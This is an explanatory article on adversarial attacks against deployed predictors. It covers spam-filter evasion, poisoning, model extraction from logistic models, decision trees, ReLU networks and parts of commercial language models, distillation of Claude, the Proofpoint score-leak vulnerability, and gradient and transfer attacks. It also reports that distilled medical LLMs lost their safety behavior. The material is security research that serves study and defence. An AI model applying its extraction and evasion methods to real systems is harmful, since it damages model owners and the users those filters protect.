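# Adversarial manipulation of deployed predictive models and the limits of robust prediction

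## What does it mean to attack a predictor that is already in use?

A predictor is any system that maps an input or a history to a label, a score or a forecast. Examples include spam filters, fraud scores, malware scanners, face recognition systems and programs that forecast prices. Most are now built with machine learning: engineers give a program many past cases with the right answers attached, and the program adjusts the numbers in a formula until the formula reproduces those answers reasonably well. Once a predictor is in use, some of the people it is applied to benefit from its errors, such as a spammer whose advertisement is classified as a private letter or a thief whose payments with a stolen card look ordinary.

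Adversarial machine learning is the study of what attackers can do to predictive models and what might stop them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates the first demonstrated attacks on spam filters to 2004 and counts more than 11,000 preprints on the field between 2021 and July 2024. Its taxonomy, AI 100-2, is the current edition of the vocabulary that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains for the subject.

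### From a score to a decision

SpamBayes, a spam filter whose source code is public, is a convenient example, and Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) used it in *The security of machine learning*. During training, SpamBayes splits past emails into tokens, mostly words, and gives each token a score that roughly estimates the probability that an email containing it is spam. When a new email arrives, the filter combines its tokens' scores into one score for the message, treating each token as independent evidence, and compares the result with two thresholds. It labels the message spam if the score is above the upper threshold, ham (legitimate mail) if it is below the lower one, and unsure if it is in between.

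In a simplified filter, every word *i* has a weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, and the score *s(x)* of a message *x* is the sum of the weights of its words. The filter blocks the message when *s(x)* ≥ *t*, where *t* is a single threshold. To use invented numbers, suppose "pills" weighs 3, "discount" weighs 2, "meeting" weighs −2, and *t* is 4. The message "discount pills" scores 5, so the filter blocks it. Adding the word "meeting" lowers the score to 3, and the message goes through, though it is still the same advertisement. The decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predictor's answer changes from one label to another, runs between those two messages. Until somebody retrains the filter, its weights and threshold stay fixed, so the boundary does too, and the same message gets the same answer every time.

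The filter can block a legitimate message (a false positive) or let spam through (a false negative). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that SpamBayes, after training on 1,000 messages, classified 98% of legitimate mail correctly but only 80% of spam. Most users would probably accept that imbalance, since losing a letter from the bank is worse than spending a second deleting an advertisement. Barreno and colleagues regard a filter that misjudges 10% of legitimate mail as unusable.

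A query is an input that someone sends to the predictor to see what it returns. Spammers can open an account with their victims' mail provider, send themselves a draft and see which folder it lands in. Barreno and colleagues mention bounced emails and remotely loaded images as less obvious sources of feedback. If an image is stored on the spammer's own server, a request for it is a sign that someone has opened the message.

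### Sorting the attacks

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, proposed a scheme whose terms later surveys still use. An attack is causative if the attacker influences the training data, and exploratory if the attacker leaves training alone and works on what came out of it. It is an integrity attack if the aim is to get harmful inputs accepted, and an availability attack if the aim is to make the system useless to its owners. And it is targeted if only one particular input matters to the attacker, or indiscriminate if any error will do. These choices are independent of one another, which makes eight classes. The spam scenarios that Barreno and colleagues added in 2010 cover the four main combinations:

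| | Integrity: harmful input gets in | Availability: normal use breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Causative: the attacker influences training | Harmless emails that share their words with a coming spam campaign | Spam stuffed with everyday words, so that the filter later blocks everyday mail |
| Exploratory: the attacker leaves training alone | Spam reworded until it passes | Spam with the victim's address as sender, so that bounces and angry replies flood the victim's inbox |

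Whether an attack is targeted changes its odds of success a good deal. A spammer with many sales pitches, each in many versions, needs the filter to miss only one of them, and so is more likely to succeed than a spammer who must get one fixed pitch through.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues keeps much of this structure. It sorts attacks by stage (training or deployment), goal (availability, integrity or privacy), and the attacker's knowledge and capabilities. The six capabilities concern the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs at deployment, and query access. People who attack a finished model have at most the last two. They typically carry out an evasion attack, which means changing an input so that the model gives the wrong answer the attacker wants. In the older vocabulary, this is an exploratory integrity attack. Barreno and colleagues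 and Huang and colleagues both note that the known attacks by real spammers on deployed filters tend to be of this kind.

Poisoning, the newer name for causative attacks, differs from evasion because it happens before the model is finished. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that records only which words occur can't distinguish the two texts, so if it trains on the harmless one as legitimate mail, it learns to treat the sales pitch as legitimate too. Poisoning can be very effective (relatively few attack emails wrecked SpamBayes in their experiments), but the attacker needs a way to influence the training data, and the defenses differ from those against evasion.

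Attacks on privacy are a third family, which Huang and colleagues added to the scheme in 2011. The attacker queries a model to learn about the data behind it, for instance whether a particular patient's record was in the training set. The model's predictions may all be correct during such an attack, so it too lies outside the present subject. The categories overlap somewhat. NIST classifies model extraction, the rebuilding of a model from its answers, as a privacy attack, but a stolen copy is also very useful for testing evasions. Many filters also retrain on the mail they receive, so a message that evades the filter may later become training data. For now, the model is assumed to be fixed.

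### What attackers want, know, change and pay

Barreno and colleagues assume that each label an input might receive carries a loss for the defender and a loss for the attacker, where a negative loss is a gain. Usually the defender's loss is the attacker's gain, and for convenience they treat the two as equal, though they say their arguments do not depend on this. In the familiar case the attacker wants false negatives, but an unscrupulous merchant may want false positives on orders sent to a competitor.

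How much an attacker knows varies even more. With black-box access, the attacker can send queries and see the answers but can't see the model's internals. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's parameters (the weights and the threshold, in the toy filter) and can compute with them. Definitions of "white-box" differ somewhat. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for full knowledge, including the training data, and call everything between that and black-box access gray-box. *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), applies it to any attacker with some information about the model or its training data. White-box access becomes more plausible for an outsider when a company ships its model inside a phone app, where, as Papernot and colleagues point out, reverse engineering may recover the internals.

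Huang and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, the principle that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic hopes of secrecy. They assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. The features the model measures may stay secret, though standard ones are easy to guess, and the training data is the most likely of the three to stay hidden. They also warn that a defender who plans only for an attacker who knows everything, and can therefore construct the best possible attack, may be too pessimistic about real attackers.

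Attackers are limited in what they can change. Spammers write every word of their messages, but they do not fully control an email's route or arrival time, and they cannot control the information that mail relays add on the way. Malware must still run after its author disguises it. Image researchers usually represent such constraints with a perturbation budget, a limit on how far the attacker may change an input. An adversarial example is an input changed within stated limits so that the model misjudges it.

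Attacks also have drawbacks for the attacker. A spam message full of odd spellings and irrelevant paragraphs may get through but sell nothing. Queries take time, and a flood of them may look suspicious. According to Barreno and colleagues, an attacker who knows nothing about the shape of the decision boundary may need a number of probes proportional to the size of the space of possible inputs, whereas one who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen ones. Theorists have often asked how many queries it takes to find the input that evades a given model and is best for the attacker, or one close to the best. Huang and colleagues observe that real attackers rarely need anything so good, since one message that gets through and still sells is enough.

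The recorded cases fit the view that attackers use no more effort than they need. According to Vassilev and colleagues, ID.me, a face recognition service that several US state workforce agencies used to verify identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, many of them by people seeking unemployment benefits. The methods included masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. The count does not show how many attempts succeeded. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used various wigs to get fake driver's licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Vassilev and colleagues also describe work by Apruzzese and colleagues on a commercial detector of phishing pages, websites that imitate a bank or a shop to collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers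 identified 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computed anything. The sample excludes pages that fooled the detector completely, because it would not have marked them as uncertain. Still, it is evidence that crude methods are in use, and attackers have little reason to develop better ones while crude ones work.

### Why average accuracy says little about an opponent who searches

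Vendors usually describe a predictor by its accuracy, the share of test inputs it gets right. Engineers keep these inputs out of training, and the measured accuracy carries over to daily use provided that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as those in training and testing, a condition statisticians call stationarity. Barreno and colleagues attribute the whole difficulty of secure learning to the failure of this condition. They model the encounter as a game. The defender picks a learning procedure *H*, which turns training data *X* into a model *f* = *H*(*X*). The attacker picks a procedure *A*, which turns whatever the attacker can find out about *X* and *f* into a new distribution of inputs, *P* = *A*(*X*, *f*). The game is then scored on inputs from *P*. Because the attacker acts after the model is trained, *P* can consist entirely of inputs that the model gets wrong.

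A model may misclassify many inputs even if the test found no errors. Accuracy is an average, so it gives almost no weight to inputs that rarely occur. Papernot and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a model could be 100% accurate and still be wrong throughout regions of the input space that have probability zero under the test distribution. For example, almost nobody writes an email that consists of an advertisement for pills followed by four paragraphs of meeting minutes, so a spam filter can misclassify all such emails with almost no effect on its accuracy until a spammer starts sending them.

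Suppose that a filter wrongly passes 1 spam message in 1,000, and that a spammer tries different messages, each with that same chance, independently of the others. The probability that the filter catches all of the first *n* is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>.

For *n* = 1,000 that is about 63%. The spammer reaches a 50% chance after 693 tries and 95% after about 3,000, and a script can easily make that many. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the tries are independent, and without it they could be too high or too low. If all the versions contain the same link and the filter blocks that link, a thousand tries are no more likely to succeed than one. But if the spammer uses each answer to adjust the next draft, the search can go much faster than random guessing.

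One lucky try becomes a problem because the spammer can reuse it. While the filter stays the same, a message that passed once will pass again, even if the spammer sends it to a million inboxes. The filter's error rate on that campaign is 100%. If the campaign makes up a tenth of all incoming mail and the filter errs on 1 in 1,000 of the other messages, its overall error rate rises from 0.1% to about 10%, even though it would still score 99.9% on the old test set.

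### Two meanings of "perfect prediction"

The phrase can mean that a predictor makes no errors on a fixed population. If an input *x* and its true label *y* are drawn from a distribution *D*, the probability that the predictor *f* gives *f(x)* ≠ *y* must be zero. This is logically possible. A lookup table achieves it for a finite list of emails with known labels, and for a larger population, testing a model on a random sample at least gives an estimate of how close it comes. People usually have this sense in mind when they call a model nearly perfect.

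It can also mean that a predictor makes no errors about an opponent who reacts to it. There is then no single *D* to sample from, so the probability of error has to be zero under every distribution the opponent could produce after learning about *f*. Testing on past cases cannot establish this, because the opponent has not yet chosen the future ones.

The difficulty of meeting the stricter demand depends on what the opponent can change in response. A spammer can change the message but not the fact that it is spam. A filter that classified every possible message correctly would therefore still work perfectly when spammers adapted, and whether such a filter can exist is a question about learning and the shape of decision boundaries. The problem is different when the opponent controls the outcome being predicted. If someone announces that a driver will turn left at the next junction, the driver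 can hear this and turn right. The forecast may have been well founded when it was made, but no amount of further data on the driver's habits would have made it correct.

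## What can an attacker learn by sending queries?

With enough queries, an attacker can rebuild some predictors completely. The difficulty of this kind of model extraction depends mostly on the type of model and on how much information each answer contains. An attacker learns much more from a probability with several decimals than from a label alone.

### Models that return probabilities

Logistic regression is one of the simplest predictors in wide use. Like the toy spam filter, it adds up weighted features, and it then converts the sum into a probability. With two features *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, and a constant *b* called the intercept, the probability is

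*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *b*)</sup>).

Anyone who sees *p* can undo the conversion by taking the log-odds:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *b*.

Each answer therefore gives the attacker a linear equation. There are three unknowns, so three well-chosen queries are enough:

| Query (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
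|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | *b* = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.881 | 2 | *w*<sub>1</sub> + *b* = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | *w*<sub>2</sub> + *b* = −1 |

The intercept is 0 and the weights are 2 and −1. Three queries have effectively given the attacker white-box access to a black-box model, so the attacker can compute its answer to any other input without sending it. For (1, 1) the log-odds are 1, so the model would return 0.731. If the owner blocks everything that scores above 0.5, the attacker also knows that the decision boundary is the line 2*x*<sub>1</sub> = *x*<sub>2</sub>.

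A model with *d* features has *d* weights and an intercept, so recovering them takes *d* + 1 queries, provided that none of the resulting equations follows from the others. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested this on logistic models they had trained on public data sets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Their copies gave the same label as the originals on every input they tested, and the probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. A model trained on millions of records takes no more queries to copy than one trained on a few hundred if both have the same features.

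The researchers then attacked two commercial services, Amazon and BigML, which let customers upload data, train a model on it and obtain predictions for a fee. They trained the target models in their own accounts and extracted them through the public interface. Every copy made the same predictions as its original on 100% of the inputs tested.

| Service and data set | Type of model | Queries | Seconds | Cost |
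|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Circles | Logistic | 278 | 28 | $0.03 |
| Amazon, Iris | Logistic | 644 | 68 | $0.07 |
| Amazon, Digits | Logistic | 650 | 70 | $0.07 |
| Amazon, Adult | Logistic | 1,485 | 149 | $0.15 |
| BigML, German Credit | Decision tree | 1,150 | 631 | Depends on the owner's fee |

Amazon's default settings cut each numeric feature into bins and gave every bin its own weight, so extracting the Circles model took more than three queries even though the data has only two features. The attackers first had to find the edges of the bins, which they did by moving one feature at a time and noting where the output changed.

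Decision trees need a different method because they contain no equation to solve. A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests (is the loan above a certain amount, does the applicant own a home) until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, which determines the answer. BigML returned a confidence score with each answer, and most leaves had a unique score, so the score usually identified the leaf. In the German Credit tree, only two of the 26 leaves shared both label and score. The attackers changed one feature at a time, noted when the score changed, and used those changes to reconstruct the tests.

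These experiments show that the services revealed enough information for an attacker to steal a paying customer's model. They aren't evidence that anyone had done so, because the researchers attacked their own models. The researchers also worked out details that Amazon had left undocumented. They guessed how the service prepared its data, extracted a model on that assumption, and checked whether the copy agreed with the original.

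### Models that return only labels

An attacker can find the decision boundary by binary search even if the service returns only "blocked" or "allowed". Suppose a fraud filter blocks a payment of $1,000 but allows an otherwise identical payment of $0. The attacker tries $500, keeps whichever half of the range still has different labels at its two ends, and repeats. Each query halves the range, so after 20 queries it is about a millionth of its original width, or a tenth of a cent. The same procedure works along the straight line between any two inputs with different labels, as long as the attacker can construct the inputs in between.

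Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, used this to recover linear classifiers, the family to which the toy spam filter belongs. Their attacker starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it allows. The procedure for numeric features runs as follows:

1. Change the features of the blocked input, one after another, to match the allowed one. At some point the label flips, and the feature changed last must have a weight other than zero.
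2. Use binary search on that feature to find a point almost exactly on the boundary, then step one unit away from the boundary along the same feature. Multiplying all weights and the threshold by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged, so the attacker may set the size of this feature's weight to 1.
3. For each other feature, search for the distance it has to move before the label flips back. A feature that must move by 0.5 has a weight of size 2, and one that must move by 4 has a weight of size 0.25. The direction of the move gives the sign.

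Lowd and Meek treated copying the model only as a means of evading it. Their attacker has an ideal input, such as the most persuasive version of an advertisement, and every departure from it loses some value. The attacker wants the input that gets through with the least loss. When each feature has a fixed loss per unit of change, the attacker needs to change only one feature, the one with the most weight relative to that loss. Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can come as close as desired to the smallest possible loss with a polynomial number of queries, meaning a number that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

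Words in an email are harder because an attacker can only add or remove a word, not change it gradually. Lowd and Meek showed that even deciding whether a particular word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, meaning no efficient general method is known. But a spammer does not have to solve this problem. If all changes count equally, the spammer can start from a message that passes and keep undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the message still passes. The result has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

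They tested this attack on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One was a naive Bayes model, which treats words as independent evidence, and the other was a maximum entropy model. The simulated spammer could add or remove words from a list of 1,000 common English words. It typically needed 34 changes and about 25,000 queries to get past the naive Bayes filter, and 12 changes and about 10,000 queries to get past the maximum entropy filter. More than half of the disguises used at most 17% more changes than the minimum possible. The attack could not start in 16% of runs against the first filter and 28% against the second, because no exchange of words between the two starting messages changed the label. The filters also blocked 10% of legitimate mail, which is more than most users would tolerate, so an ordinary filter would probably be easier to evade.

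Tramèr and colleagues measured how many more queries an attacker needs when a model hides its probabilities. On their logistic models, Lowd and Meek's method took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations. A less exact method needed fewer. The attacker trains a rough copy on a few answers, queries the points where the copy is least certain, and trains again. With 827 queries on average, this produced copies that matched the original on more than 99% of tested inputs. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes extraction take more queries, but it remains practical for small models.

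### Neural networks made of linear pieces

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. In a common design called ReLU, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the whole network behaves like a single linear formula. If an attacker moves the input along a straight line, the output follows straight segments, with a kink wherever a neuron switches. The attacker can find these kinks by binary search.

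An attacker can use each kink to find the ratio of a neuron's weights. Suppose a neuron in the first layer computes 2*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> − 1, and the next layer multiplies its output by 3. The neuron's sum is zero at the input (1, 1), so there is a kink there. Suppose the rest of the network contributes a slope of 4 in the direction of *x*<sub>1</sub> and 1 in the direction of *x*<sub>2</sub>. The attacker measures slopes of 4 and 1 on the side where the neuron is off, and 10 and −2 on the other side. Subtracting the first pair from the second cancels the contribution of the rest of the network and leaves 6 and −3, which have the same ratio as the neuron's weights. The attacker can then work out the constant, because the sum has to be zero at (1, 1).

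The attacker does not yet know which side is "on", so can't tell weights of 2 and −1 from weights of −2 and 1. After further work to determine the sign, the attacker can compute the first layer's output and attack the second layer in much the same way, and so on to the last.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, carried this out and compared it to breaking a cipher, with the weights as the secret key. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand an attacker who chooses the inputs, and nobody designs neural networks to do this. From a network of about 100,000 parameters that recognized handwritten digits, they extracted a copy with about 3 million queries in under an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 3 parts in 100 million on any input. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the architecture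 (the number and size of the layers), can submit any input, and receives scores at full precision. In the general case, the computing time needed to determine the signs also grew exponentially with the number of neurons. Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, avoided this exponential growth with techniques that took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer.

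Researchers took longer to find extraction attacks on networks that return only labels. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack that in theory recovers an equivalent ReLU network from labels alone, and reported that it took several hours on one processor core for a network with 100,000 parameters. The computation needed to recover the neurons' signs still grew exponentially. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) proposed a polynomial-time method, but *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) disputed that it always runs in polynomial time. Some neurons are almost always on, and to learn their weights directly, the attacker has to find inputs that switch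 them off, which becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. Ito, Miura and Todo proposed recovering the missing weights from later layers instead.

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, September 2026) reports the first complete extraction of trained deep networks using only labels. According to the paper, earlier tests on trained networks relied, for the sign-recovery step, on a program that could read the network's internal values, which a real attacker cannot do. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs. However, the networks were very small, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and the inputs were random noise, so the figure does not establish how well the copies would agree on real images. The attack also still assumes that the attacker knows the network's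 architecture. That assumption is the subject of another paper from the same month, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026).

### What researchers have taken from commercial language models

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT are far too large for these methods, but researchers have extracted parts of them. A language model gives a score to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. It computes these scores in its last step by multiplying an internal list of *h* numbers by a large matrix, the embedding projection layer. Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same *h* columns of that matrix. An attacker who obtains more than *h* lists can find *h* by counting how many of them are linearly independent, and can then work out the matrix, up to a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the output.

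In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted the entire projection matrices of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. This confirmed for the first time that the models' hidden dimensions (*h*) were 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. They also found the exact hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its whole matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries. The projection matrix is only one of a model's many layers and can't work as a language model by itself. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists other isolated parts that researchers have stolen, including prompts and the decoding algorithm (the procedure that picks the next token from the scores).

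### Copies trained on the model's answers

An attacker can also collect many queries and the model's answers, then train a new model on them. In fidelity extraction, the copy should give the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. In task accuracy extraction, it only has to be good at the same task, which is enough for a business that wants a free spam filter. Copying the filter's mistakes is useful to a spammer, although even a rough copy may be enough to design messages that fool the original.

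Attackers who query large language models usually want to build a capable model of their own by training it on the responses, a method called distillation. Developers also routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Many of the prompts requested step-by-step reasoning, code or the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

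Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. The totals average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may be no more than a busy legitimate user sends. In response, Anthropic tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, built classifiers to detect such copying, and began sharing technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers.

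All of these figures come from Anthropic, the accuser, which also uses them to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Fortune (2026) treated the matter as an allegation and took its numbers from Anthropic's post. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations, but it did not publish the underlying records. It also did not measure how much of Claude's ability the new models acquired.

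A copy trained this way may lack whatever the attacker did not sample. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), researchers trained copies of a medical language model only on its answers to harmless questions, and the copies lost the original's safety behavior. This result gives some support to Anthropic's warning that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep their safeguards. By contrast, a copy with exactly the same weights would refuse the same requests as the original.

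### The Proofpoint email filter

Proofpoint's email protection product for organizations wrote details of its spam scoring into each message's header, a block of technical text that most recipients never look at. The scores were meant for administrators. But if someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, and the organization's mail server was set up to return such messages, the bounce went back to the sender with the header attached. Any bounce gives a spammer some feedback, but this one also included a numeric spam score.

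According to *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could collect these scores, train a "copy-cat" model on them, and study the copy to write emails that would get better scores from the original. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the underlying vulnerability record, links to public code called Proof-Pudding and to slides from the 2019 DerbyCon security conference. So people outside the company did this to a deployed commercial filter without access to its internals. Neither record mentions a criminal campaign that used the method.

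Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepts that the vulnerability affected all versions of the email product but rates its severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. It says the copied score was an interim value in one of Proofpoint's spam engines and did not directly decide what to block. Proofpoint updates its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also use a second engine, which adjusts its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail to nonexistent addresses before it could bounce, and told them they could remove the header without losing protection.

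Proofpoint has an interest in playing the problem down, but its objections are reasonable. The copy reproduces only one component of the decision, and it may be out of date if the rules have changed in the past week. But these objections don't show that the copy was useless. A message that gets a better score from one engine has one fewer obstacle to pass, and the general vocabulary of spam probably takes longer than five minutes to change.

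### What makes extraction expensive

The number of queries needed to extract a model depends most obviously on its size. A logistic model takes about one query per parameter. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov needed about 30 per parameter for a 100,000-parameter network with one hidden layer. A smaller network, with two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters, took about 370,000 queries, or more than 90 per parameter, so depth also increases the number needed. Errors also build up from layer to layer. In their attack, an error of one in a million in the first layer's weights grew to one in ten thousand in the second, which prevented recovery of the third until they found a way to refine each layer before moving to the next.

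An attacker needs even more queries when the model returns only labels, without scores. Tramèr and colleagues used an average of 108,200 queries per model to copy small neural networks under this restriction, and the copies matched the originals on about 99% of test data. They doubted that this would save money compared with paying for predictions, but an attacker who hopes to get past a fraud detector might still find it worthwhile.

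Prices and delays matter more for attacks that need many queries. In 2016 Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction and took about a tenth of a second to answer, so 3 million queries sent one at a time would cost about $300 and take three and a half days. That is not much for a valuable model, but it gives the service plenty of time to notice the traffic. An attacker who spreads the queries over many accounts has to obtain those accounts.

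Some methods also fail if the attacker can't set the features directly. Lowd and Meek's search needs an input exactly halfway between two others, and there may be no email or program file that produces it. Finally, the target may change during the search. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of the current filter would help against a later one. A slow extraction is more exposed to such changes than a quick one.

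An attacker who only wants to get something past a filter can avoid many of these queries. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends Lowd and Meek's results to classifiers for which one of the two classes forms a convex region, where the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Its algorithms find an undetected input that differs from the attacker's preferred input by close to the smallest possible amount, again with a polynomial number of queries and without reconstructing the decision boundary.

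## How does an attacker turn access into a wrong prediction?

An evasion attack is a search for the affordable change that most favors the wrong answer. Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), writes it as an optimization problem:

minimize *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*′) over all changes *δ* with *c*(*δ*) ≤ *ε*.

Here *x* is the original input, *f* is the model, and *y*′ is the answer the attacker wants. The loss *L* measures how far the model's output is from that answer, *c* measures the size of the change or its disadvantage to the attacker, and the perturbation budget *ε* is the limit on *c*. An attacker who will settle for any wrong answer maximizes the loss on the right answer instead. The attacker can also swap the objective and the constraint and look for the change with the smallest *c* that produces the wrong answer, as Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer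 did. How the attacker solves the problem depends mostly on the type of access.

### Many small changes

Suppose a linear model has 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Moving one feature by 0.1 shifts the score by only 0.001. But an attacker can lower every feature with a positive weight by 0.1 and raise every feature with a negative weight by 0.1, so that every shift lowers the score. The score then falls by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0. If the model blocks inputs that score above 0, an input that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2 and gets through, even though each feature moved by only 0.1.

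In general, if each feature may move by at most *ε*, the largest possible shift is

*ε*(|*w*<sub>1</sub>| + |*w*<sub>2</sub>| + … + |*w<sub>d</sub>*|).

This sum gets larger as features are added, unless their weights shrink to compensate. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers for the attacker to adjust. (Whether every classifier must have inputs that fool it is a separate question.)

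Random noise of the same size does far less damage. If each of the 1,000 features moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the shifts cancel, and the total is typically about 0.03. A model can therefore be very stable under random noise and still fail against an attacker who knows the signs of its weights.

The result also depends on how the budget measures a change. In the same linear model, a budget of 0.1 can mean three quite different things:

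| What the budget of 0.1 limits | Best attack | Shift in score |
|---|---|---|
| The change to each feature | Move all 1,000 features by 0.1 | 1.0 |
| The Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of squares) | Move all 1,000 features by about 0.003 | 0.03 |
| The sum of all changes | Move one feature by 0.1 | 0.001 |

According to Vorobeychik, earlier security research mostly used the second and third measures, while research on images mostly uses the first and second. He thinks the difference comes more from research conventions than from analysis of what attackers can do.

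### Following the gradient

For small enough changes to its input, a neural network behaves almost like a linear model. Its gradient at an input is a list of slopes, one per feature, which serve the same role as a linear model's weights. An attacker with white-box access can compute this gradient exactly, using the same procedure engineers use for training, and then adjust the input instead of the model's parameters.

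The fast gradient sign method does this in one step. It moves every feature by the full budget in whichever direction increases the loss on the right answer *y*:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub>*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)).

For the linear model this is the best attack possible under a limit on each feature. For a curved one it can fail, because the slopes at the starting point may be wrong by the time the input has moved. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the score

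*s* = 2*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 3*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>,

starts at (0, 0), and may move each feature by at most 1. Both slopes are positive there, so the one-step method goes to (1, 1), where the score is 0, the same as before.

Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and recomputes the slopes after each one. If a step takes the input outside the budget, the method moves it back to the nearest permitted point. With steps of 0.25, the attacker first moves to (0.25, 0.25) and then (0.5, 0.5). The second slope has turned negative there, so the next steps lead to (0.75, 0.25) and (1, 0). The first feature is now at its limit, but the second keeps falling until the input reaches (1, −1) after eight steps in total. The score there is 4, the highest within the budget.

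Repeated steps aren't generally guaranteed to find the best change. They can stop at a point that is better than its surroundings but worse than some point further away, so a failed gradient attack doesn't prove that a model is safe. Attackers often restart from several nearby points. Some features, such as the presence of a word, can't change gradually. For these, Vorobeychik notes that local search, which tries individual changes and keeps the useful ones, can be very effective.

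### Attacking a copy

An attacker who can't see the target model's gradient can train a copy on the target's predictions, attack the copy with white-box methods, and send the resulting input to the target. This is a transfer attack. The copy can be poor overall as long as it resembles the target near the input that the attacker wants to change.

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, use this fact to keep the copy small. For each image they attack, the procedure is as follows:

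1. Draw 10,000 images at random from a separate collection and select those closest to the image under attack. With that image included, this gives a set of 300.
2. Ask the target to label the set, and train a small copy on the answers.
3. Use repeated gradient steps to find a change that fools the copy within the budget.
4. Send the changed image to the target. If the target makes the same mistake, the attack has succeeded.
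5. If not, add the failed image and the target's answer to the training set, narrow the search to a smaller region around the failed image, and repeat from step 2.

Each failure corrects the copy in the area where the attacker is searching. Chistyakova and Pautov prove that the method finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds, and they propose using it to show that a model does not meet a robustness standard. The proof holds only if the copy matches the target on every stored image with some margin of confidence, and the attacker must be able to find an input that fools the copy. Both conditions concern the attacker's own model, so the attacker can at least check them.

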